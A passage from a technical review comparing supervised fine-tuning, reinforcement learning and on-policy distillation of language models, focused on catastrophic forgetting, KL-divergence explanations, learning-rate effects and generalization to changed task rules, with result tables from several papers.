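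They compared GRPO with REINFORCE, which here used the raw rewards of 1 and 0 as weights, as 1–0 Reinforce does. Each cell below gives the change on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
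| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned much less than GRPO, which explains some of its good retention. Its fairest comparison with SFT is Qwen on Countdown, where it gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing. But even this comparison is flawed. Joshi, Srebro and Malach note in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) that the released SFT answers for Countdown contain no reasoning steps, so they may have taught the model a new, terser way of answering as well as the puzzle. GRPO's results on MMLU with Llama are stronger evidence, since GRPO learned more than SFT and forgot less.

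GRPO had about the same gains and losses with and without the KL penalty, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

### Sampling once and sampling every epoch

Chen and colleagues also tested two kinds of filtered self-training. In Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained on the same correct answers in every epoch (one pass through the data). In Iterative-SFT, the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. Iterative-SFT caused little or no forgetting, and its accuracy on the new task was comparable to or higher than that of SFT on the larger model's answers. The researchers concluded that approximately on-policy data can be enough to limit forgetting.

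In the first epoch, both arms train on the starting model's answers. From the second epoch on, they differ in two ways: Iterative-SFT's answers come from a more recent model, and they are new. Self-SFT repeats the old answers and can fit their chance patterns, as with the repeated passes over ten samples in the previous section. The theorem doesn't account for this overfitting because it assumes the full filtered distribution rather than five draws from it.

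A third arm that trains on new answers from the *starting* model in every epoch could separate the effects of repetition and staleness. If that arm also kept old skills, repetition would be the cause of the loss and staleness would be harmless. Sampling new answers from the current model also helps it learn, because it may now solve prompts on which its first five answers were all wrong.

Other experiments also suggest that training on the model's own recent text reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the answers GRPO had produced during training caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model being trained wrote correct answers with extra information in its prompt, and SFT on those answers caused more forgetting than an on-policy method with the same teacher. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised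 Fine-Tuning* (2026) used SFT for the new tasks and mixed in the model's own outputs to reduce forgetting of old ones. With a replay budget of 10%, the average performance loss on earlier tasks fell from 13.93 points to 0.65 in the hardest case. The paper attributes this to the on-policy distribution, but replaying low-scoring outputs worked less well than replaying old training data, so the score also matters.

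### One peak and two peaks

Chen and colleagues explain their results with the two directions of KL divergence. Let π* be the ideal policy and π the model's policy. SFT minimizes KL(π*‖π), which penalizes the model for missing anything that π* does. RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π‖π*), which penalizes the model for doing things that π* rarely does. The second objective allows the model to drop a whole peak of the target distribution, so one would expect RL to cause more forgetting than SFT.

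One simulation used bell curves on a line. The target had an old peak at −3.0, with 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5. A model with one peak had to move or stretch it to reach the new peak. By the time the model covered 90% more of the new peak, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak and RL had lost 0.70, which matches the usual expectation.

The result reversed when the model started with two peaks, one near the old skill and a smaller one at 0.5. RL moved the smaller peak to the new task and left the other largely unchanged. SFT at a high learning rate took probability from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap, and at a low learning rate it failed to learn the new task. The researchers consider two peaks more realistic because large pretrained models can already do many things. RL also began to cause forgetting when they increased the distance between the new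 peak and the model's smaller one from 3 to between 4 and 6.

The simulation helps explain the result, but it is a loose model of training. It represents an old skill as a second peak for the same prompt, whereas a language model's old skills are mostly answers to other prompts. Also, RL is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π*) only when it includes a KL penalty, which was mostly unnecessary in the experiments.

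### Disagreements over the advantage and the KL law

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, give a different explanation. They trained a 7B Qwen model that handles images and text on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level on each task by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 points under GRPO. They attribute the difference to GRPO's advantage, which is zero when all sampled answers to a prompt get the same reward. GRPO therefore doesn't update the model on prompts it always solves or always fails, while SFT still trains it towards the demonstration. They describe this explanation as empirically motivated, without a formal proof.

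Chen and colleagues reply that REINFORCE has no such advantage term and still retains old skills. This counts against the particular formula but not the broader idea, because REINFORCE is selective in the same way as GRPO, only noisier. When the model fails every time, all the rewards are 0 and REINFORCE makes no update. When it succeeds every time, all the weights are 1, and the updates cancel on average by the zero-gradient identity. This selectivity needs both a reward and the model's own samples, so Lai's and Chen's explanations overlap more than either group suggests.

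On-policy training didn't always preserve old skills. With step-by-step reasoning, training with ReMax, another on-policy algorithm in the study by Lai and colleagues, cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5% to 35.4%. SFT cut it to 30.6%. In robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that replacing RL with SFT brought back severe forgetting, but so did removing any other single component of its recipe.

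The second dispute concerns the link between forgetting and KL(π0‖π). Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across all their smaller models, methods and tasks. Pooling the tasks makes this a harsh test of the link, because typical KL values differ widely between tasks. Training Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO produced a KL of about 4 on MMLU and about 71 on Countdown, with almost no forgetting in either case.

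Comparing methods on the same model and task is fairer. GRPO always had the smallest KL and the least forgetting, as the law predicts. The law did worse at ranking the two kinds of SFT, because the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six combinations of model and task. On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT with a KL of 3.0, but 11.9 points after SFT on the larger model's answers with a KL of 9.2. Some of these gaps are small, and the KL estimates use only 100 examples. Still, KL seems to separate GRPO from SFT much better than it separates one SFT run from another.

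### The learning rate

Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL. Chen and colleagues did try a lower rate for Self-SFT. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs.

Joshi and colleagues lowered the batch size along with the learning rate. With 12,000 examples and two epochs, cutting the batch from 128 examples to 16 raises the number of updates from about 190 to 1,500, so smaller steps can still add up. They reran four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*, with three random seeds each. The cells again show the change on the new task and the average change elsewhere.

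| Model and new task | SFT, settings from the original code | SFT, lower rate and smaller batch | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

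In the first row, SFT learns as much as GRPO and forgets nothing, even though it trains only on another model's answers. The original study's most dramatic result, a 33-point loss, came mostly from its settings. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that learning without forgetting requires on-policy data.

GRPO still has an advantage in the 1B models, but a much smaller one than before. The advantage may be larger than the table shows, because each GRPO result comes from a single configuration, while SFT used new settings.

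The objection applies less clearly to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from a broad sweep of settings, but its results also conflict with those of Joshi and colleagues. On the same set of chemistry questions, Joshi and colleagues found that SFT could raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 34.6 points while losing 1.4 points elsewhere. *RL's Razor* reported substantial forgetting at high accuracy for the 3B, 7B and 14B versions. Joshi and colleagues' run used a learning rate of 0.00003 and a batch size of 16, and the *RL's Razor* sweep included both values. Something other than these two settings must explain the disagreement, perhaps the demonstrations or the choice of benchmarks for old skills.

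Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with on-policy self-distillation, tuning both to maximize the sum of learning and retention. The two did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the US bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on old skills, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With losses limited to 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the bar exam and self-distillation 18.5. Self-distillation's losses also stayed mild over a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training seems to make retention easier, and on some tasks it improves the best result available, but carefully tuned SFT can get much of the benefit.

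Part of the measured forgetting may occur because a model still has the knowledge but fails to produce an answer that the test accepts. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that required a free-form response, such as code or a worked solution, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options.

### Tokens that contradict the model

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, looked for the source of the damage in individual tokens. They call a token a confident conflict if the model gives it very low probability and gives nearly all the probability to a different token. For example, the model may strongly favor "ball" where the demonstration has "truncated icosahedron". SFT data from a stronger model contained a clear cluster of such tokens. The model's own samples contained few, which is almost true by definition,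 since a model rarely samples tokens it gives very low probability.

Ignoring, during training, the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated forgetting, even though a different model had written every answer. This result makes the on-policy explanation more specific. Training on a model's own samples may cause little forgetting because it seldom requires overriding a confident prediction.

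Diao's group attributes the harm to large gradients, but the gradient with respect to the model's token scores is only about 1.4 times as large when the model is sure of one rival token as when it is undecided among many. The total change needed to make a token as likely as its rival differs far more. If the token starts at 0.1% and the rival at 99%, training has to close a gap of ln 990, or about 6.9, between their scores, whereas tokens that start equally likely have no gap.

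Ignoring these conflicts can hurt maths performance. In a harsher test, Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, and Qwen3-4B's average maths score fell from 68.3 before training to 65.6 after it. Their final method instead multiplies each token's loss by the model's entropy at that point. With Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary SFT raised the maths average from 43.8 to 66.5 but lowered general benchmark scores by 3.2 points, while the weighted version raised the maths average to 65.5 and lowered general scores by 1.1 points. With GLM4-9B, weighting only reduced the drop in general scores from 6.0 points to 3.9, so confident conflicts can't be the whole cause there. The method would also hinder training meant to correct a confident mistake.

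The same experiments count against a simple reading of the KL law. Adding a KL penalty to SFT slightly increased forgetting in two of the three models and reduced how much maths all three learned. The penalty was a poor substitute for training on data that was already close to the model's own distribution.

None of this explains why changing how a model answers new prompts should damage its answers to old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that one exists in a small linear classifier. Each question has two possible answers with different meanings, and each answer can be worded in several ways, such as "4" and "four". The teacher always gives the correct meaning but prefers certain wordings.

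SFT teaches the classifier those preferences by raising the scores of the preferred wordings. Because the scores depend on features that old and new prompts share, this also changes the wordings' scores on old prompts. The classifier outputs the wording with the highest score, so if the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, a favoured wording can overtake the correct answer to an old question. Liang and colleagues show that, for a limited period of SFT, the classifier must then make errors on a task it had mastered, even though every demonstration was correct. RL rewards all correct wordings equally, and the classifier makes no errors under it.

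The proof for RL assumes exact gradients and a classifier that starts with equal probability on every wording. Real models start with some wordings much more likely than others, and plain policy gradient tends to amplify these differences, as the terse and long answers showed. RL can therefore change a real model's style too, though towards wordings that were already likely rather than towards a teacher's.

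## On-policy distillation: the model's own answers with a teacher in place of the reward

In on-policy distillation, as in RL, a model trains on its own answers, but a second language model replaces the reward. The model in training is called the student, and the second model, called the teacher, scores every token the student writes. If the student keeps its old skills as well as an RL-trained model does, its own training did not need a reward to preserve them. What else we can conclude depends on what information the teacher's scores contain.

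### How a teacher scores an answer

One training step works like this:

1. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x, as in RL.
2. The teacher receives the prompt and the student's answer, and computes the probability it gives to each token after the text before it. The teacher writes nothing.
3. The loss adds up the differences between the two models' log-probabilities:

loss = Σ [ log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token) ], over the tokens of y

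4. The optimizer uses the negative of each token's difference as that token's advantage. Tokens that the teacher finds likelier than the student does become more probable, and the others become less probable.

The loss, averaged over the student's answers, equals KL(π_student‖π_teacher), which is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every answer. The two models normally need the same tokenizer because the teacher has to score the student's exact tokens (Lambert, *Lecture 7*).

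In an example from Thinking Machines, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero because they melt, but the student did arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. A correctness reward would have given every token in the response the same negative weight.

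The three-answer model from the first section shows how much the choice of teacher matters. Here each answer is a single token, and the two teachers being compared are both right 96% of the time. The balanced teacher answers tersely with probability 0.72 and at length with probability 0.24. The long-winded teacher answers tersely with probability 0.06 and at length with probability 0.90.

| Answer | Student's probability | Score from the balanced teacher | Score from the long-winded teacher |
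|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and terse | 0.30 | +0.88 | −1.61 |
| Correct and long | 0.10 | +0.88 | +2.20 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | −2.71 | −2.71 |

The balanced teacher's scores work like a correctness reward, with one value for right answers and another for wrong ones. The long-winded teacher also penalizes short correct answers, even though the student wrote them.

The theory in *RL's Razor* is that, of the many policies a correctness reward allows, RL finds one near the starting model. Distillation from a fixed teacher, however, has only one perfect solution, which is to match the teacher. Sampling from the student changes the path and speed of training, but not that solution. If training runs to completion, the student ends at a KL divergence of 0.73 from its starting point with the balanced teacher and 1.77 with the long-winded one.

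### Origins in imitation learning

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* to fix a mismatch in ordinary distillation between the text a student trains on and the text it later generates. When a student trained only on a teacher's text makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, which makes further errors more likely.

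Robotics researchers had met the same problem when training machines to imitate experts. They found that a pure imitator's total error can grow with the square of the task's length. If an expert instead labels the situations the learner gets into, the error grows only in proportion to the length. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, because their result counts wrong actions, while distillation compares probabilities.

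Agarwal and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and varied the share of training text that the student wrote. The rest came from a fixed set of worked solutions. On school maths problems, the teacher scored 27.9% and the student started at about 10%. The student's accuracy generally rose as its share of the training text increased beyond a quarter. These experiments measured how well the student learned the task and did not test whether it forgot other tasks.

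Thinking Machines places the method in a grid with SFT and RL:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Density of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Someone else | Every token |
| RL | The current model | One score per answer |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | Every token |

The grid leaves out where the signal's information comes from. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) includes the teacher's information as a separate part of the method, alongside the student's text and the update rule.

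### Restoring instruction following

Thinking Machines tested whether distillation could bring back a lost skill. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on those documents. The model learned some of their content but got much worse at following instructions. Mixing in 30% chat data written by the original Qwen3-8B prevented most of the loss.

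The researchers then ran on-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This stage used no company documents.

| Model | Questions about company documents | IF-eval (instruction following) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

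Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed-data model had lost on IF-eval and improved its knowledge of the documents. But most of the difference between 45% and 83% came from the chat data. The published scores don't include distillation of the model that had fallen to 45%. The experiment also didn't compare distillation with an equal amount of further SFT on the original model's answers, so it can't isolate the effect of having the student write the text.

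A later test, in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), began with a larger loss. SFT on chemistry questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's instruction-following score from 74.3% to 35.3%, and distillation from the original model raised it only to 52.9%. The average over six older skills fell from 65.5% to 53.4% after SFT and recovered to 60.2% after distillation, which hardly changed the chemistry score. Distilling from an earlier version of a model can therefore repair much of the damage without erasing the new skill, but the repair may be far from complete.

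### The same model with a demonstration as the teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a method that tries to prevent the damage. The teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt contains the question, an expert's answer to it, and an instruction to write its own answer. The student sees only the question. Training teaches the student to respond as it would if its prompt also included the expert's answer.

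This works only if the demonstration makes the model better without changing it too much. On a tool-calling task, the model chose the right call 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with the matching demonstration. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for an SFT model.

Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the average over the six older skills.

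| New task | Before training | SFT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more than SFT models on every task and forgot much less. When one model learned the three tasks in sequence through self-distillation, it also kept its ability on each earlier task while learning the next. The method could also teach new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the self-distilled model answered 98% of indirect questions about them correctly, compared with 80% for the SFT model.

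The result depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. On chemistry, the 3B version did worse than SFT, while the 7B version did four points better and the 14B version seven. Students also picked up odd habits, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when their prompt contained no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens removed most of these habits.

On-policy distillation differs from SFT in both the training target and who writes the training text. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students offline on text written by the demonstration-prompted teacher. On tool use, these students did better than those trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained on-policy. Training on its own text therefore seems to have helped the student learn the task, but this test did not measure forgetting.

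The choice of settings also favoured self-distillation on retention, because the researchers picked each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone. This puts a method at a disadvantage if its forgetting depends strongly on the learning rate, which may be why SFT compared so much worse here on chemistry and tool use than it did in the tests by Joshi and colleagues.

### The same teacher with different authors

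Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran a cleaner test of the effect of who writes the text. For each task, they trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher, froze it, and distilled it into a 1B student. Either the student or the teacher wrote the answers, and in both cases the teacher supplied its full set of next-token probabilities. They also varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence separately.

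Forgetting depended almost entirely on the learning rate. At 0.00001, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers. At 0.00005, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer sweep on Countdown, the number puzzle, students that trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than those that trained on their own in nearly every comparison. The best accuracy on the new tasks was about the same, at 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

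The direction of the KL divergence had a larger effect on learning. Forward KL, KL(π_teacher‖π_student), gave accuracies between 71% and 73% in every configuration, while reverse KL, the direction in the loss above, ranged from 35% to 72%. Reverse KL worked better on the student's own text. Under forward KL, the gradient on each token's score is the difference between two probabilities, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The gradient under reverse KL involves the logarithm of their ratio, which can become very large when the student often writes a token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability.

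The source of the text did matter in two other tests. Students that trained on their own text did better on a harder version of Countdown. In the other test, the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students switched to Spanish almost completely in every configuration except when they trained on their own text with reverse KL, where they still answered mostly in English. A probable reason is that the teacher, given an English beginning, still assigned a reasonable probability to an English continuation. Whether a student picks up a teacher's incidental habit can therefore depend on the combination of text source and loss.

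This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that training on a model's own text is enough to protect its old skills. However, the students were small, with at most 1.5B parameters, and most of the evidence comes from answers of around 100 tokens, which leave less room for errors to build up. In one maths experiment with longer answers, there were signs that students learned better from on-policy text, but forgetting still varied with the learning rate.

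### The same author with different teachers

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, changing the teacher while the student always wrote the answers. They first trained several pretrained Qwen models on maths, once with SFT on worked solutions and once with RL on a correctness reward. Each trained model then became the teacher for a fresh copy of the model it had started from. The students all used the same learning rate and never received a reward themselves.

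The cells show the change in maths accuracy, then the average change on seven benchmarks of other skills, in percentage points.

| Starting model | SFT teacher | Its student | RL teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.8 / −4.5 | +2.2 / −2.7 | +6.5 / +0.2 | +6.2 / −0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +14.9 / −2.9 | +8.9 / −2.2 | +10.0 / +0.7 | +10.8 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.0 / −2.8 | +13.0 / −4.1 | +14.1 / +0.8 | +14.2 / +0.8 |

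Students of RL teachers learned more maths than students of SFT teachers and kept their other skills. The students of SFT teachers forgot some of theirs even though they also wrote their own answers, so on-policy sampling alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. Both groups took on much of their teachers' pattern of gains and losses, as we would expect from the example with the long-winded teacher.

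The SFT teachers passed on some stylistic habits, such as opening answers with "Okay" or "Alright", which the starting models rarely did. Ignoring the teacher's score on the first token raised the students' maths accuracy by 3.4 points on average but barely affected their other skills, so these openings explain some of the poor learning but little of the forgetting.

The SFT teachers had trained at ten times the learning rate of the RL teachers. A lower rate might have produced an SFT teacher that forgot less and caused less forgetting in its student. The experiment shows that how the teacher was trained matters, but it doesn't show that only RL can produce a good teacher.

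A smaller experiment in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* found much less influence from the teacher. The task was to fix a bug while changing as little code as possible. The SFT teacher rewrote far more than it needed to, with an average edit score of 0.450 against 0.063 for the RL teacher, where lower is better. The SFT teacher's student scored 0.059 and the RL teacher's student 0.055, so the excessive editing did not carry over. On a general coding benchmark, the SFT and RL teachers scored 28.6% and 32.0%, and their students scored 29.7% and 31.4%, which preserved about half of the gap. Because the experiment covered only one task and the gaps on the coding benchmark were small, it weakens the case for a general rule more than it contradicts the maths results.

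### Equal distance, unequal forgetting

Nie (2026) argues in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that what matters is the text after which the model receives its training signal. Nie calls this text, which is the prompt plus the answer so far, a state.

Nie deliberately over-trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base with SFT on school maths problems, which damaged its maths and its other skills. Nie then used the damaged model as the teacher for on-policy distillation. Retention below is the average share of its original score that a model kept on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and a subset of MMLU.

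| Model | Maths accuracy | Distance from the original | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8% | – | – |
| Over-trained SFT model (the damaged teacher) | 42.0% | 0.01093 | 0.826 |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 46.6% | 0.01092 | 0.952 |
| Mild SFT model | 51.2% | 0.00956 | 1.001 |
| Student of the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 0.01470 | 0.981 |
| RL model | 47.2% | 0.01098 | 0.990 |

The damaged teacher and its student were equally far from the original model, yet the student kept much more of its earlier ability. The student of the mild SFT model had moved further from the original than either of them and kept even more of that ability. So distance alone, at least by this measure, cannot explain forgetting.

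This does not refute the KL law from *RL's Razor*, because Nie measured distance from the original model with maximum mean discrepancy instead of KL divergence. This measure compared simple word-based features of the models' texts, and two models can be equally far from the original but differ from it in quite different ways. The experiment was also very small, with one 0.6B model, one training task and two retention tests. Nie trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model.

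Comparing the two equally distant models also doesn't isolate the effect of the source of the states. One model is the teacher and the other is its student, so the comparison lacks a second student trained on the teacher's own text. The successful distillation runs also trained the student to reproduce short continuations of its text written by the teacher. The version that used only next-token probabilities collapsed to 4% on maths.

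Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the change in a model's next-token predictions on the new task doesn't predict forgetting. They measured this change using a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. When they distilled an untrained Qwen3-8B into Qwen2.5-7B on maths prompts, the student's maths predictions changed about a seventh as much as under RL, but its predictions on other tasks changed three times as much as under RL. The student lost 2.7 points on those other tasks, while the RL model lost nothing. The change in predictions on the other tasks tracked forgetting more consistently, but this explains less, because a model can hardly lose accuracy on a task without changing its predictions there.

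### What replacing the reward can show

If an effect of RL persists when a teacher replaces the reward, the effect doesn't require a reward during the student's own training. Something other than the student's sampling could still have caused it, and a reward could have contributed earlier.

Good retention after on-policy distillation could come partly from the dense scores, which make training efficient. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with RL and then distilled the result back into the base model. RL took 70 steps, and distillation reached the same level in fewer than 10. A student that needs so few updates has less opportunity to drift. Density doesn't guarantee retention, though, because SFT also has a dense signal, and so did the students that forgot in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

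That experiment also shows how well a teacher can transmit the effects of a reward. The base model acquired the RL model's behaviour without receiving a score for correctness, because the teacher's probabilities already reflected such scores. Large developers use this deliberately. According to *Through a Distributional Lens*, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 both combine specialist models through on-policy distillation, and the final model does not go through RL. An audit of the final training stage alone would miss the rewards that had shaped the teachers. The same applies whether the teacher reliably refuses harmful requests or is misaligned.

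Even a teacher with no RL in its history defines a reward in the mathematical sense. Shenfeld and colleagues show that self-distillation is equivalent, on average, to RL with the reward

r(x, y) = log π(y | x, demonstration) − log π(y | x)

An answer scores higher if the demonstration makes it more likely. The method therefore needs no checker or human rating, but like any training signal, it still favours some answers over others.

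A better test of whether retention needs an explicit reward uses a teacher that has never been trained with one. Xu and colleagues tried this by having a pretrained model with the worked solution in its prompt teach a copy of itself that didn't have the solution. In the three larger models, the students lost at most half a point on other skills, but their maths scores changed by only −3.0 to +1.1 points. This is weak evidence because the students learned so little. The self-distillation results are more informative because those students learned a great deal and kept their old skills. However, they started from an instruction-tuned model that had already been through post-training.

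## Generalization to new rules, tasks and values

A model that keeps its old skills may still fail to apply a new one outside its training conditions. The common belief that RL generalizes better than SFT draws heavily on *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025), which changed the rules of a task after training.

### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 under the rule in the training prompts, and as 11, 12 and 13 under the rule in the test prompts. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The researchers also tested changes in appearance, with red cards instead of black ones and cities other than New York.

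The experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that takes text and images as input. A first round of SFT trained it to follow the answer format, because RL failed without this step. One copy of the resulting model then continued with SFT and another with RL, each using the same amount of compute.

| Test | Starting point | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
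| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

When the rules changed, most of the gap between RL and SFT came from SFT lowering performance. In text navigation, RL finished 90.5 points above SFT but only 11.0 points above the starting point. RL improved on the starting point by much more when only the appearance changed.

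The experiment can't show which part of RL matters, because the RL copy both wrote its own answers and received a reward for them. A third advantage was that it could retry after a wrong answer, with a message from a checking program in its prompt. RL raised accuracy under the new card values by 5.99 points with ten checking steps, but by only 0.48 points with one.

Kings counted as 10 in every training prompt, so neither the reward nor the demonstrations directly favored a model that read the rule over one that always used 10. The difference plausibly arose because the starting model already read the rule at least some of the time, and training on its own answers did little to change that. RL failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a copy that had overfit to the old rule after too much SFT.

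### Prompts that never vary

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) blame the fixed wording of the prompts. They reran the card game with other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The models trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", which the test prompts replaced with letters or numbers.

They also built a "fake" test, where the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the old words, so a model could pass only by ignoring the prompt. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates.

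| Training | Old commands | Letters | Numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT on answers, with varied commands | 91% | 92% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 100% | 73% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT on reasoning, with varied commands | 100% | 97% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL | 90% | 76% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

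Lin and colleagues found that after ordinary SFT, a model could still solve a puzzle, but its answers no longer depended on the instructions. They fixed this by replacing the puzzle's four commands with random words in each training example and defining those words in the prompt. A search algorithm produced the answers, so the data was entirely off-policy, and training used no reward. Varying the prompts helped more than penalizing movement away from the starting model.

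Varied commands did not help with harder puzzles, but demonstrations with reasoning did. This gain is weaker evidence against RL because the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with RL on each task, and the researchers discarded its wrong answers. They also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests, including those with new rules. Their Llama model solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles after RL, so its poor results on the variants show little about how well RL generalizes.

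### Sampling one token at a time

*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) aims to give SFT the benefit of on-policy data without running RL. It keeps the expert demonstrations, but at every position in the expert's answer, the current model samples 256 candidates for the next token. A candidate gets a reward of 1 if it matches the expert's token and β = −0.1 if it does not.

The baseline was SFT on the same 5,000 maths problems, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Across five models, the method scored higher than SFT by 1.2 to 8.6 points on the maths average, 0.8 to 3.1 points on code and 0.3 to 1.4 points on general reasoning. There was no RL run, so it is unknown how much of the gap between SFT and RL the method closed.

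It is also doubtful that sampling caused the improvement. Let p be the model's probability for the expert's token. If the candidates come from the model's ordinary distribution, the average update is

p · ∇ log p + β · Σ π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = ∇p + β · ∇(1 − p) = (1 − β) · ∇p

where the sum is over all the other tokens a. Since ∇p equals p · ∇ log p, this is the SFT update multiplied by p and a constant, and a developer could compute it without sampling anything. Ming and colleagues sample from a slightly flatter distribution, so the equality is only approximate. They point out a version of this equivalence themselves for β = 0.

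On average, the method mostly changes the weight of each expert token. A token with a probability of 1% gets about a hundredth of its usual weight. This is similar to the experiments where Diao and colleagues ignored tokens that contradicted a confident model. The text before each token still comes from the expert, so the model isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes.

The shared learning rate is another problem, because reweighting the loss changes the size of the updates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for each method in *Towards On-Policy SFT*. With Qwen2.5-7B, they got 17.1% on competition maths when weighting every token by p, compared with 23.9% for ordinary SFT.

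### Rewriting the demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues changed both the loss and the data. They first needed a measure of whether a token looks like the model's own, and chose

φ = log p + H

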